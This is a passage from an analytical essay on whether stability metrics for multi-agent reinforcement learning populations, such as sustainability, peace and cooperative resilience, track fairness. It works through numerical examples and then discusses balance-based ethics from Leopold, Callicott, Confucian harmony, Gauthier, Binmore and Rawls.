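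Maximizing the sum led to more equal shares here but to two harvesters in Cleanup. A likely reason is that the people could withhold their contributions. A planner that gave them little would soon have had less to distribute, so treating them well raised the total. If agents keep working whatever they receive, such a planner has no reason to share with them.

### Who chooses the objective

Researchers chose the formula in the AI Economist and in the 2025 study, as did Xu and colleagues when they set κ. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that even a designer who asks only for an equilibrium has made a choice. In its example, the total payoff is 2 at the equilibrium and 6 at another outcome.

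Voting, as in Koster's 2022 experiment, gives the decision to the people it affects. But a majority can vote for a rule that burdens a minority. The method also needs participants who can compare the results and express a preference, and the agents in Harvest and Cleanup have no vote.

Clifton and Riché leave the choice to the parties that send the agents, calling it an ethical judgement, and would like them to agree on a welfare function before the agents start. Each party then has a reason to misstate its own goals in order to get a better deal. The parties' power also matters. In the version of the product used in bargaining theory, known as Nash welfare, each party's return counts only to the extent that it exceeds what that party would get if talks failed. Suppose two parties divide 100 units, and without a deal one would get 40 and the other nothing. The formula is then

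$$(x - 40)(100 - x)$$

which is highest at *x* = 70. The weaker party gets 30. It is exploited if the baseline is an equal split, but not if the baseline is having no deal. If the stronger party's 40 came from keeping the other away from a shared resource, the formula counts the proceeds of that exclusion as the stronger party's starting point.

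## Whether measures of a population's stability track fairness

Since people disagree about which welfare function is right, a designer might prefer to optimize a measure that looks more neutral, such as how long a population sustains its resource or how well it recovers from a shock. If stable populations were generally fair, optimizing for stability would also promote fairness. We can test this by making up populations with a known distribution and calculating their stability scores.

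### Two made-up populations

Suppose five agents play Harvest for 1,000 steps and none of them fires a beam. In the first population, one agent picks 96 apples at an even pace, and each of the others picks one apple at a random time. In the second, every agent picks 10 apples in the first ten steps, which strips the orchard.

| Returns | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
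| 96, 1, 1, 1, 1, spread over the episode | 0.10 | 0.24 | about 500 | 5 |
| 10 each, all at the start | 0.05 | 1 | 5.5 | 5 |

The first population scores far higher than the second on sustainability but far lower on equality. Sustainability depends on when agents get apples, while equality depends on how the apples are divided among them. Four of the five agents are ten times better off in the second population, at least within a single episode, even though it ruins its orchard.

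The distribution does affect sustainability in one way, because Perolat and colleagues average the times of each agent's rewards and then average across agents. An agent with one apple therefore counts as much as an agent with 96. Suppose the rich agent picks its 96 apples in the first 96 steps, and the other four agents each pick one apple at step 900. Sustainability is then (48.5 + 4 × 900)/5, or about 730. That is higher than in the first population, although 96% of the apples are gone within a tenth of the episode.

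An agent that receives nothing has no average reward time, so anyone who uses the measure has to leave that agent out or assign it a value. Suppose the rich agent picks its apples evenly again, and the other four get one apple each at step 10 before it drives them off. Sustainability is (500 + 4 × 10)/5 = 108. If it drives them off before they pick anything, the score rises to 500 when we leave them out of the average and falls to 100 when we count their reward time as zero. Leaving them out therefore makes complete exclusion look much more sustainable than nearly complete exclusion.

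### Peace and deterrence

The peace metric measures the average number of agents in play, regardless of what they can do there. Suppose one of twelve agents guards the only rich patch, and each hit removes another agent for 25 steps. While the others still try to get in, the guard hits them 80 times per 1,000-step episode. The population loses 2,000 of its 12,000 agent-steps, so peace is 10 out of 12. Once the others learn to keep away, the guard needs only four hits per episode, and peace rises to 11.9 even though the guard still has the patch to itself.

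The patch is no more open than it was before. The outsiders may be worse off, because some of the earlier intruders probably got a few apples before the guard hit them. An experimenter could detect the deterrence by disabling the guard's beam, letting all the agents keep learning, and checking whether the outsiders come back. The low earners who stopped moving in Demir and colleagues' version of Harvest would also have counted as peaceful whenever nobody removed them.

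Peace does not track sustainability either, since the orchard in Perolat and colleagues' main experiment recovered while peace was falling.

### The cooperative resilience score

Unlike these measures, the score that Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* involves a shock. They define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare. To measure it, they run the same population with and without a disruption and compare the two.

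The comparison uses several curves, each of which follows one aspect of the group's welfare over time. For a given curve, let $P(t)$ be its value with the disruption and $R(t)$ its value without it. The disruption comes at time $t_d$, performance reaches its lowest point at $t_f$, and the period allowed for recovery ends at $t_r$. Two ratios describe the decline and the recovery:

$$F = \frac{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} R(t)\,dt}, \qquad G = \frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} R(t)\,dt}$$

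The score for the curve is their average, weighted by time, with the period before the disruption counted as full performance:

$$J = \frac{t_d + F\,(t_f - t_d) + G\,(t_r - t_f)}{t_r}$$

Suppose a shock hits at step 250, the low point comes at step 350, and the episode ends at step 1,000. If the population keeps 60% of its normal apples during the decline and 80% afterwards, the score is (250 + 60 + 520)/1,000 = 0.83. A score of 1 means the shock made no difference overall. The score also depends on when the shock arrives, so a population that loses everything at step 500 and never recovers still gets 0.5.

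If there are several shocks, the method combines the scores for successive ones, $J_1$ and $J_2$, in a way that favours improvement:

$$\frac{J_1 + J_2}{2}\,\bigl(1 + J_2 - J_1\bigr)$$

A population that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, while one that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56. Results are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The last step takes the harmonic mean of the scores for all the curves, which pulls the result toward the lowest score.

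Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the score on the Melting Pot version of Harvest with four curves: apples left per agent, trees left per agent, an equality index based on the Gini coefficient of what agents had eaten so far, and the group's hunger level. They compared trained reinforcement learners with agents that ran on GPT-4. In one set of tests, they removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the apples on average, up to three times per run. Scores generally fell as the removals became larger or more frequent, and the trained agents mostly scored higher than the GPT-4 agents. With 30% removals, however, the trained agents scored higher after three removals than after two, which the researchers attribute to the bonus for improvement.

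In the other tests, two greedy bots joined the group for a while, and the GPT-4 agents scored higher than the trained agents. After the bots left, the GPT-4 agents returned toward their normal rate of consumption, while the trained agents went on eating as before. Each curve averaged only five episodes, so small differences between scores mean little.

### Why lasting inequality does not lower the score

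The score can miss unfairness even though one of its four curves measures equality, because it compares a disturbed population with the same population undisturbed. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues note that this reference need not be an ideal. If the undisturbed population is very unequal, so is the reference.

Take the population with returns of 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and suppose that its equality is 0.24 at every moment, with or without the shock. Then F = G = 0.24/0.24 = 1, and

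$$J = \frac{250 + 1 \times 100 + 1 \times 650}{1{,}000} = 1$$

In a second hypothetical population, equality is normally 0.9 but falls to 0.72 after the shock. Both ratios are 0.8, and the score for equality is 0.85. The table compares the two populations, assuming they do equally well on the other three curves.

| | Equality after the shock | Score for equality | Scores for apples, trees and hunger | Overall score |
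|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal population | 0.24 | 1 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.94 |
| More equal population | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.90 |

The unequal population ranks higher although its equality is a third of the other's. The harmonic mean does not correct this, because it penalizes low scores and the unequal population has a perfect score for equality.

A shock that hurts only the rich agent can even raise this part of the score. If it cuts the returns to 48, 1, 1, 1 and 1, equality rises from 0.24 to about 0.28, which gives an equality score of about 1.1, even though no agent gets more apples than before.

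The equality curve falls when a shock makes the distribution worse. The greedy bots did this by taking apples that others could have eaten, and the longer they stayed, the lower the overall scores were. So the score can show whether a disruption adds to inequality, but not how much inequality existed beforehand.

### Rewards learned from the score

Learning from a score can lead agents to behave fairly even when the score is a poor measure of fairness. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a reward from the score. They placed two agents on an 8 by 8 grid with one tree of 16 apples and recorded 500 runs in which both moved at random. Halfway through each run, a disruption removed some of the apples. They ranked the runs by resilience.

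From the ranking, an algorithm learned a reward for each state of the game. Write $\hat R(\tau)$ for the total learned reward over a run τ. For each pair of runs in which $\tau_1$ is the more resilient, the best-performing method applies the penalty

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \delta - [\hat R(\tau_1) - \hat R(\tau_2)]\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero once the more resilient run receives at least δ more reward than the other. The margin δ is either 1 or the difference between the two resilience scores. New agents then trained on the learned reward alone or on a hybrid that also rewarded each agent for the apples it ate. A third group trained only on rewards for their own apples.

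Some versions scored high on resilience by eating very little, which preserved the apples but left the agents with low rewards. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore also considered the agents' rewards, how often they ate the last apple, and how much results varied. They chose a hybrid whose learned part used hand-designed features of the game. Its good results depend partly on that design, which encouraged agents to keep apart and stay near apples.

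The final test had longer episodes and three kinds of disruption: a loss of apples, a period of slow regrowth, and 150 steps in which one agent moved at random. Hybrid agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes. On average, they ate more than self-interested agents (trained on their own apples), QMIX agents (trained with a standard method for teams), and agents that moved at random, and their apples lasted longer. They were significantly more resilient than the self-interested and random agents, but their resilience did not differ significantly from that of the QMIX agents.

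A larger test used four agents, a 16 by 16 grid and three trees:

| Training | Resilience | Apples eaten | Steps before the apples ran out or the episode ended | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward | 0.89 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| Own apples only | 0.81 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| Random moves | 0.27 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The hybrid agents again avoided collapse more often and ate more. Their advantage in resilience over the self-interested agents was not statistically significant, so the method improved sustainability and consumption more clearly than resilience, the score it was built on.

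Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also describe the behaviour as fair, but their main results do not show this. They treat eating the last apple as a sign of selfishness, but this measure concerns the tree's survival, not the agents' shares. In the test with two agents, they report average consumption, which is the same for a 50–50 split as for a 90–10 split. The agents also took different roles. One roamed the grid while the other stayed near the right edge and harvested with little movement, and their shares could have been equal or very unequal.

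The ranking includes a Gini index and a separate consumption curve for each agent. Each curve compares what an agent gets after the shock with what it normally gets, so it detects a loss but not an unfairly small normal share. An agent that normally gets one apple and still gets one after the shock scores 1, and for an agent that normally gets nothing, the ratio is zero divided by zero. The training data may add to the problem, because two agents that move at random have no lasting roles, so the ranked runs probably contained few examples of one agent systematically shutting out the other.

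### Whether inequality undermines stability

Unfair populations might tend to break down, even if stable ones need not be fair. In *Avoiding the Bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) studied how differences in power affect an equal convention. In each round of their simulation, every agent visits another, and the two play a version of Chicken. The agents are ranked, and if both play hawk, the higher-ranked agent gets *f* and the other gets nothing. The table shows the payoffs used in most of the simulations, with the higher-ranked agent's payoff first.

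| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | *f*, 0 | 1, 0.4 |
| **Dove** | 0.4, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Agents can act differently depending on whether they are the visitor or the host, so the population can follow a rule such as "visitors play hawk and hosts play dove". Payoffs in each meeting are then unequal, with 1 for the visitor and 0.4 for the host, but agents that visit and host equally often all average 0.7.

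Differences in power can break this rule once *f* reaches 0.4, because a higher-ranked agent that meets a hawk then does at least as well by fighting as by yielding. The agents at the top can therefore play hawk in both roles. When 20 agents met at random, most of them kept to the rule until *f* was near 0.7. Beyond that, the top half always played hawk and the bottom half always played dove, so a settled two-class system replaced the equal convention.

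When agents could learn whom to visit, however, they avoided bullies, and most of the population kept the rule however large *f* was. Lower-ranked agents earned more than higher-ranked ones because they received more visitors. An agent that visits once and hosts three times in a round gets 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, while a bully that nobody visits gets at most 1.

In the last version, an agent's rank rose and fell with its accumulated payoffs. Successful hosts gained rank, became bullies, lost their visitors, and sank again. Every agent spent about as much time at each rank as any other, so their long-run payoffs were equal. Ranks, strategies and partners kept changing. The rule persisted as agents changed rank, and the equality depended on those changes. About 11% of meetings were fights between hawks, compared with 31% when partners met at random.

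Avoiding bullies works in this model because an agent earns payoffs by meeting others. In the walled orchards, by contrast, the agent that held a territory lived off its apples, and others that stayed away were doing what it had taught them to do. Hosts in the model also can't turn visitors away. Foley and colleagues add that if agents change partners slowly, the cycles can become so long that, for practical purposes, the same agents stay ahead.

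*Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2026) studies inequality among agents that differ in how well they reason. Its 200 simulated agents choose both their moves and which kind of game to play, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma or a coordination game. A norm is a kind of game that the population settles on. Each agent has a precision λ and plays a move with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where *u* is the move's expected utility. When two moves differ in expected utility by 1, an agent with λ = 0.1 picks the better one 52% of the time, and an agent with λ = 2.5 picks it 92% of the time.

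Across many settings of the model, total payoffs were higher where inequality was greater. Precise agents exploited less precise partners, which raised the average payoff and widened the gaps between agents. Payoffs were most equal where everyone played almost at random. Another group of settings combined fairly high payoffs with norms under which one agent's gain was largely another's loss.

Some stable norms in the model also served the population badly. Risk aversion alone drew populations toward games in which everyone defects, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and no small group could change such a norm without making itself worse off. Mengesha and colleagues compared different populations rather than following one as its inequality grew, so they do not show whether inequality leads to collapse or prevents it. But some of the stable outcomes they found were rich and unequal, and others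 were poor and equal.

### Why punishment can stabilize any norm

Punishment gives a more general reason to separate stability from fairness, because it can stabilize other behaviors as well as cooperation. The classic source is *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992).

Suppose five agents pick 10 apples each, and the norm is that four of them give 5 apples to the fifth. If one refuses, each of the other four agents fines it 2 apples and loses half an apple doing so. The refuser keeps 5 apples but loses 8, so it ends up worse off. The norm also requires agents to fine anyone who doesn't join in the fining. A giver that doesn't join in saves half an apple but loses at least 6, because the receiver and the other two givers each fine it 2. Every agent therefore does best to give and fine as the norm requires.

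In general, if *n* agents follow a norm that costs each of them *c*, and every other agent fines a violator by *p*, obeying pays when

$$(n-1)\,p > c$$

This condition does not depend on what the norm requires or whom it benefits. The same fines would enforce equal sharing, or a rule that everyone must throw away 5 apples. In the example, the receiver ends up with 30 apples and the others with 5 each, which gives an equality score of 0.6. Since everyone obeys, nobody fires or is fined, and the orchard looks peaceful and productive.

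The rule about punishing non-punishers matters because punishing others reduces an agent's own reward. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that an agent that punishes defectors provides a public good, which agents that cooperate but never punish can exploit. Without some further incentive, these agents would outcompete punishers, and the norm could go unenforced.

How far the result applies to people is disputed. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes two models by Boyd and Richerson. In the first, punishers target only free-riders, and substantial cooperation survives. In the second, they also target cooperators that don't punish, which is what allows anything to be stable. The paper calls this extra assumption questionable for humans and the general conclusion premature. But a designer of software agents can build the assumption in, and the folk theorem gives a similar result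 without it.

Some evidence suggests that learning agents can benefit from an arbitrary rule. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents to forage where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, which made it hard to learn which berry had caused the harm. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, because others punished them for it before the illness set in.

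The experimenters then added a taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a "silly rule". The agents lost food for no direct benefit, but their overall returns rose because the extra rule gave them more practice at enforcing rules. The taboo applied to every agent, so the experiment does not show that learners would also come to enforce a rule that burdens only some of them.

### When optimizing stability would produce fairness

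A designer who optimizes stability also gets fairness if unfair treatment would disturb the population. This requires that the disadvantaged agents can respond to the treatment and that the stability measure falls when they do. Suppose five agents produce 100 apples together, and production stops if any of them leaves. Four of the agents can each get *b* apples elsewhere, so a division lasts only if it gives each of them at least *b*. The table shows the lasting division that gives the fifth agent the most.

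| What each of the four can get elsewhere | Returns | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 40, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1 |

Stability guarantees the four agents only what they could get by leaving, so it ensures equal shares only when leaving would bring them as much as an equal share.

In Harvest, the orchard does better with fewer harvesters, so a designer who maximizes sustainability has no reason to stop an agent from leaving in protest. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when the cleaners stop work, so the designer does have a reason to keep them if the population cannot replace them. Even then, the cleaners need an alternative that is better than their present share, or a way to bargain together.

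A stable pattern can also be fair if it doesn't assign agents to fixed places. The cycling ranks of Foley and colleagues are one example, and an agreement to take turns at the river would be another. A measure of stability would have to track whether the rule persists and ignore changes in who is ahead. If it counted those changes as disturbances, optimizing it would discourage the rotation that makes the payoffs equal.

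Whether stability tracks fairness also depends on how stability is defined. In the demand game of Axtell and colleagues, a designer who maximized resistance to rare errors would choose the equal split. But this result depends on the game and the kind of disturbance. A norm with strong enough fines could make an unequal division just as resistant to errors.

Finally, a designer can build fairness into the reference value. If we compare the population whose equality is 0.24 to an ideal of 1 instead of to itself, both ratios in the resilience score become 0.24, and its score for equality falls from 1 to (250 + 0.24 × 750)/1,000 = 0.43. Optimizing this version would favour equal shares because the designer chose them as the standard.

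## The argument that stability cannot be the measure of justice

A designer who writes perfect equality into a resilience score has already decided that equality matters. Some ethical views imply that nobody has to make that decision separately. They hold that what is right depends on the health, harmony or balance of a whole system of interacting members, and not on what each member wants. If such a balance-based view were correct, a good enough measure of a population's balance would also measure its justice. The populations described so far suggest an argument against this:

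1. If balance alone fixes what is right, a stable and well-functioning arrangement cannot be unjust.
2. Some stable and well-functioning arrangements rest on exploitation or exclusion.
3. Those arrangements are unjust.
4. So balance alone does not fix what is right.

The conclusion follows if "stable and well-functioning" means the same thing throughout, but its meaning may shift. A Nash equilibrium is stable in one sense, but few people who praise the balance of a forest or a society are thinking of Nash equilibria.

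### Health as self-renewal

The best-known balance-based view comes from the American forester and ecologist Aldo Leopold. In *The Land Ethic*, Leopold (1949) enlarged the community to which people have obligations to include soils, waters, plants and animals. Leopold wrote that an action is right when it "tends to preserve the integrity, stability, and beauty of the ...", and wrong when it tends otherwise.

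Leopold doubted that self-interest could protect the land, and his remedy was a sense of obligation to the whole. In 1933, farmers in southwestern Wisconsin were offered free labour and machinery if they adopted soil-saving practices for five years. Many accepted, but afterwards they kept up only the practices that were visibly profitable. A 1937 law offered further help to counties whose farmers wrote their own rules for land use, but after a decade no county had written any. The farmers faced much the same dilemma as agents in Harvest.

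Leopold's essay describes land as a pyramid through which energy flows from the soil up to plants and animals and back again. It rejects the popular image of a "balance of nature", and Leopold did not use "stability" to mean a fixed order. Healthy land can renew itself, and *The Land Is Our Community* (Millstein, 2024) argues that this is close to what he meant. A stripped orchard in Harvest cannot renew itself, but a system can lose some of its members and still do so. Leopold's example is Western Europe, which had lost large animals and swampy forests since Caesar's time but still had fertile soil and a structure that seemed to last.

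Leopold was writing about land and did not offer a complete theory of justice between people. Yet his essay opens with an injustice between people: Odysseus, home from Troy, hanged a dozen slave-girls on suspicion of misbehaviour. At the time, this raised no question of right and wrong because the girls were his property. Leopold does not suggest that the hanging upset the balance of the household. In his telling, ethics has since expanded to cover people it once left out.

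The philosopher J. Baird Callicott went further and made balance the only standard. His 1980 essay *Animal Liberation* treats the good of the biotic community as the ultimate measure of right and wrong. A member's worth depends on what it does for the whole, so honeybees have a stronger claim to attention than rabbits, and a single deer matters less the more deer there are. Callicott compares the community to a body. Exercise strains and wears out cells, so some parts may be, "as it were, unfairly sacrificed" for the person. He also finds a precedent in Plato, who wanted rulers to control breeding through a rigged lottery. In Callicott's reading, Plato also sympathized with Athens's claim to execute Socrates even if the verdict was unjust.

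By this standard, an agent that cleans the river in Cleanup would be worth more than one that just eats apples, but only because it cleans. The group would have a reason to keep it cleaning but not to give it more apples, and that reason would weaken if other agents could easily replace it.

### Harmony as more than quiet

Confucian philosophy has a balance-based ideal, harmony, that applies directly to human society. *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (Li, 2008) traces one of its earliest formulations to Shi Bo, a minister in the late Western Zhou period, which ended in 771 BCE. Shi Bo praised the early sage-kings for harmonizing five flavours to suit the taste and six measures of sound to suit the ear. Harmony in this sense requires different elements, so a cook cannot achieve it with salt alone.

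Li's book *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2013) argues that harmony is more than agreement. People have to achieve and maintain it, and this involves tension. Li lists five features of harmony: heterogeneity, tension, coordination and cooperation, transformation and growth, and renewal. A review of the book adds that harmony comes in degrees. According to *Tension and harmony*, another response to the book, Li also rejects the view that harmony is either static conformity or well-disguised conflict.

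This rules out some of the quiet populations described earlier. Once a guard in Harvest has taught the other agents to stay away from its patch, agents rarely fire and the peace score is nearly perfect. Li could reasonably call that conflict in disguise.

A group with fixed roles in Cleanup is a harder case. Suppose two people clean the river and three harvest, the cleaners would rather harvest, and everyone coordinates well. The group improves its methods over time, and newcomers learn the roles of those who leave. All five features seem to be present, even if the cleaners get the fewest apples. The comparison with cooking doesn't help here, because a cook only has to please whoever eats the dish and doesn't have to treat the ingredients fairly, whereas the cleaners can object to their share.

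### Whether health already includes fairness

A defender of balance can reply that such a group is not really healthy or harmonious, because health includes mutual benefit and the flourishing of its members. An arrangement could then be stable and productive but still out of balance. The argument's opening premise would be false, because it treats balance as only stability and good functioning.

Ecology gives this reply little support, since a healthy forest contains many animals that live by eating others. Millstein argues that the interdependence central to Leopold's ethic includes harmful relations, such as those between competitors or between a parasite and its host.

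Mutual benefit is also a weak requirement. An extortioner and a player who cooperates with it both do better than under mutual defection, yet the extortioner takes most of the joint gain. In the demand game, a group that accepts 30% of every pie does better than it would with no deal. Requiring every member to flourish would set a minimum but would not determine how to divide the rest.

To exclude these cases, the defender has to require fair shares, and it is unclear where that requirement comes from. Suppose the members of two groups split every pie equally in one society and 70–30 in another. Both conventions last and neither wastes anything, so the societies rate equally if we judge them only on whether they renew themselves and use their resources fully. We can rate the equal society higher only if we look at the shares and already have a view about which shares are fair.

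The defender might answer that doctors also consider the state of the parts when they judge health, since a person with a strong heart and a failing liver is not healthy. But the liver matters because the person needs it, and someone who has lost their appendix can still be healthy. If each member of a society matters for its own sake, the standard for balance now includes individual claims. That view may be a good one, but someone who holds it has to know what is fair before judging whether a society is in balance.

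The argument applies only to someone who makes harmony the sole standard of justice. Confucian thinkers need not do this, because they also have a separate concept, *yi*, usually translated as rightness.

### Regan's charge and Callicott's answer

In 1983, the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan raised a similar objection to Leopold's land ethic, about killing rather than exploitation. Regan argued that if only the good of the biotic community counts, people may sacrifice an individual whenever this helps the community. He called this view "environmental fascism". Wildlife managers shoot deer when a herd grows large enough to damage a forest, and the same reasoning would seem to permit killing humans, who do far more damage. Another critic, William Aiken, inferred that the land ethic would oblige us to eliminate 90% of the human population.

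Millstein replies that Regan relied on two sentences by Leopold, who published more than five hundred pieces. The essay containing those sentences also asks for respect for fellow-members of the community as well as for the community itself.

By then, Callicott had also moved away from the 1980 position. Callicott later explained that its aim had been to separate concern for species and ecosystems as sharply as possible from concern for individual animals. In *The land ethic*, a later essay, Callicott answers Regan by pointing out that Leopold described each stage of ethics as an addition to the earlier ones. Someone who becomes a citizen of a republic still has duties as a parent. In the same way, people who acquire duties to the land still have to respect human rights.

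Such duties can conflict, so Callicott adds two principles for ranking them. Duties from older and closer communities take priority over those from newer and more impersonal ones. But duties based on stronger interests take priority over those based on weaker ones. Parents may put their own children first, for example, but not by giving them luxuries while other children in the town go without food.

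Callicott applies the principles to logging in the old forests of the American Northwest, home of the threatened spotted owl. Closeness favours the loggers, but strength of interest favours the owl and the forest, because the loggers could lose their jobs, for which others can compensate them, while the owl faces extinction. But if saving the trees meant killing the loggers, the loggers would come first.

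Critics have raised two objections to this answer. *On Callicott's Second-Order Principles* (2005) objects that Callicott never clearly explains how to identify and compare communities, so it is uncertain which community's duties come first. Hassan (2021), in *Inherit the Wasteland*, reports Y. S. Lo's objection that protections for individuals rely on ideas foreign to holism, the view that value belongs to the whole. Holists would then have to either change their theory beyond recognition or accept Regan's conclusion. Callicott maintains that both principles follow from the idea of community membership that also supports the land ethic.

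Even if Callicott is right about that, he escapes Regan's charge by conceding that the good of the whole is not the only measure of what is right. If the agents with 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1 apples were people who needed to eat, a poor person's interest in a second apple would, by Callicott's second principle, outweigh the rich person's interest in a ninety-sixth. That is a sound objection to the distribution, but it depends on how much each person needs the apple, not on how well the orchard renews itself.

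### Whether exploitation lasts

Even if this argument is right, exploitative arrangements may not be stable, and several examples in the research are not. Extortioners die out in large mixed populations, and early leaders in Harvest lose their advantage when other regions are just as good. The language model that kept cooperating with a shaper would probably escape exploitation once it learned to defect.

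Other cases are clearer examples of stability. The 70–30 split between tagged groups is a Nash equilibrium, and in simulations it lasted longer than researchers could measure. The pecking orders in Rachum and colleagues' experiments come close to Leopold's idea of self-renewal, since newcomers mostly took the ranks of the agents they replaced. Hassan describes the philosopher Eric Katz's point that if a community is like an organism, one member can replace another without loss as long as the whole still functions. Someone who thinks of a population this way would find nothing wrong with a hierarchy that keeps its shape while its members change.

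Theory favours the equal split in the very long run, but that does not help people who live under an unequal one before then. Slavery in ancient Greece lasted for centuries, and its end did not make those centuries just. A defender of balance who calls an arrangement unjust because it will eventually collapse must explain why it wronged people long before it collapsed.

A more serious worry is that these outcomes may depend on the designers' choices. In Harvest, a lasting lead required walls and a richer corner, and Weisbuch's populations reached the discriminatory convention only from a biased start. These conditions matter for predicting how often exploitation will arise, but the argument needs only one arrangement that is both stable and unjust. The pecking orders also formed among agents with equal abilities and no assigned ranks, so the designers did not choose who ended up at the bottom,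 although the payoffs they set did reward unequal roles.

### What simulated agents can show

The simulations support the claim that incentives alone can hold an unequal arrangement in place. The claim that such an arrangement is unjust concerns people who might live under it, and does not depend on whether a reinforcement learner is wronged when it gets 30 instead of 70.

Suppose two groups of people differ only in the colour of a badge. They contribute equally to everything they produce, but one group always takes 70%. Members of the other group would get nothing if they asked for more, so they never do. Most people would call this unjust. In Axtell and colleagues' model, such a division can last without force, prejudice or any difference in ability.

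People can talk, organize, leave or rebel, and a game without these moves can't show what would happen if they tried. Its results therefore apply to people only where they lack these options or where using them would do them more harm than good.

A defender of balance could also deny that the badge society is unjust. Plato, as Callicott reads him, might do so if the arrangement served the city. This position is consistent, and no simulation can refute it. But it requires giving up the judgement that the badge society is unjust, which is probably more secure than any theory of balance.

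The argument also depends on what counts as exploitation. If the word implies that someone gets less than a fair baseline, exploitation is unjust almost by definition, and the disagreement is about the baseline. For example, someone whose baseline is an open orchard that everyone strips could find nothing unjust in excluding agents from a guarded patch.

### Fairness as the result of a bargain

David Gauthier and Ken Binmore try to derive fairness from bargaining among self-interested agents. If they succeed, critics of a stable arrangement cannot simply appeal to a standard of fairness that exists before any bargain.

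Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), asks what terms rational people would accept. Each side first claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. It then gives up part of the difference between that claim and what it would have without a deal. The fair bargain makes the larger of the two concessions as small as possible, with each measured as a fraction of that side's difference.

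Take again the two parties who divide 100 units, one of which would have 40 without a deal and the other nothing. The stronger party can claim up to 100 and the weaker one up to 60. If they settle on 70 and 30, the fractions are

$$\frac{100-70}{100-40} = \frac{60-30}{60-0} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Any other division would make one of the fractions larger. The product formula gave the same division.

But Gauthier does not accept every starting point. He adapts a condition from John Locke that forbids people to improve their own position by making others worse off. Suppose the stronger party has 40 only because it keeps the other away from a shared resource, and that without this exclusion each would have 20. The bargain then starts from 20 and 20, and each side gets 50.

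Gauthier argues that this condition is rational as well as fair. In one of the book's stories, masters who want to save the cost of coercion offer to free their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, so a bargain that rests on force is unstable when the force is gone. But the masters could have kept using force, at some cost, and the arrangement might have lasted. Gauthier links fairness to what people would willingly uphold without coercion, which is much narrower than stability in general.

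Binmore, in *Natural Justice* (2005), rejects any standard of justice outside the norms that people have evolved. The folk theorem shows that repeated interaction has a vast number of equilibria, and Binmore thinks that fairness norms evolved to help people agree on one of them without a fight. In his account, a social arrangement has to be stable first, then efficient, and only then fair. He also holds that the standards people use to compare one another's gains adapt over time to reflect who has power.

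On this view, the badge society is unjust only by the standards of some actual community. If the society's own members accepted that one colour deserves more, Binmore would have no other standard for condemning it. This is a real challenge to the claim that stable exploitation is unjust.

Some evidence suggests that people do not treat all norms as conventions. O'Connor describes a study in which Amish schoolchildren agreed that working on Sunday would be acceptable if God allowed it, but most did not agree that stealing would be. Binmore could reply that evolution explains this attitude without making it correct.

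But Binmore also distinguishes fairness from stability. If every equilibrium were fair, people would not need a fairness norm to choose among them. In a community whose norm is to share equally, a 70–30 split is unfair by Binmore's account too, even if it is stable.

### A balance of forces

In *Political Liberalism* (1993) and later writings, John Rawls distinguishes a balance of forces from stability "for the right reasons". Under a balance of forces, a society is at peace only because no group is strong enough to impose its will. Rawls's example is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each side believed that rulers should uphold the true religion, so either would have ended toleration if it had gained enough power. Stability for the right reasons exists when citizens support fair institutions because they accept the principles behind them, and so would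 keep supporting them even if their own group became dominant.

Rawls's distinction suggests testing an arrangement by changing who has power and seeing whether the arrangement survives. The one at the guarded patch would probably fail if the guard lost its beam. In the pecking orders, subordinates yield only to avoid harmful fights.

Fair populations of learning agents would also fail the test. In the demand game, agents demand half because of what they expect others to demand. They do not support equal sharing on principle, and would demand 70 if the others began to accept 30. Rawls's distinction therefore cannot separate fair populations of such agents from unfair ones, because incentives keep both stable.

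Rawls distinguishes stability for the right reasons from stability that rests on a balance of forces. Among people, this distinction can separate just societies from unjust ones, but only if we first know which principles are just. Members of a lower caste may sincerely believe that they deserve their position. Their society does not depend on a balance of forces, and it could survive a change in who has the weapons. Rawls would still deny that it is stable for the right reasons, because free and equal citizens could not reasonably accept its principles.

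### Sufficient or necessary

The argument shows that balance is not *sufficient* for justice, since a society can be balanced and still be unjust. Balance may still be *necessary*, in which case every just society would have to be balanced. Different examples would refute the two claims:

| | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Equal split in the demand game | 70–30 split between tagged groups |
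| **Unstable** | Half offered and half demanded in the one-shot offer game | Extortion in a large mixed population |

The 70–30 split shows that stability does not guarantee justice, but not whether justice requires stability. To show that it doesn't, we need a fair arrangement that does not last, such as the one in Mandal and colleagues' game, where fair offers collapse after accepters who would settle for less become common.

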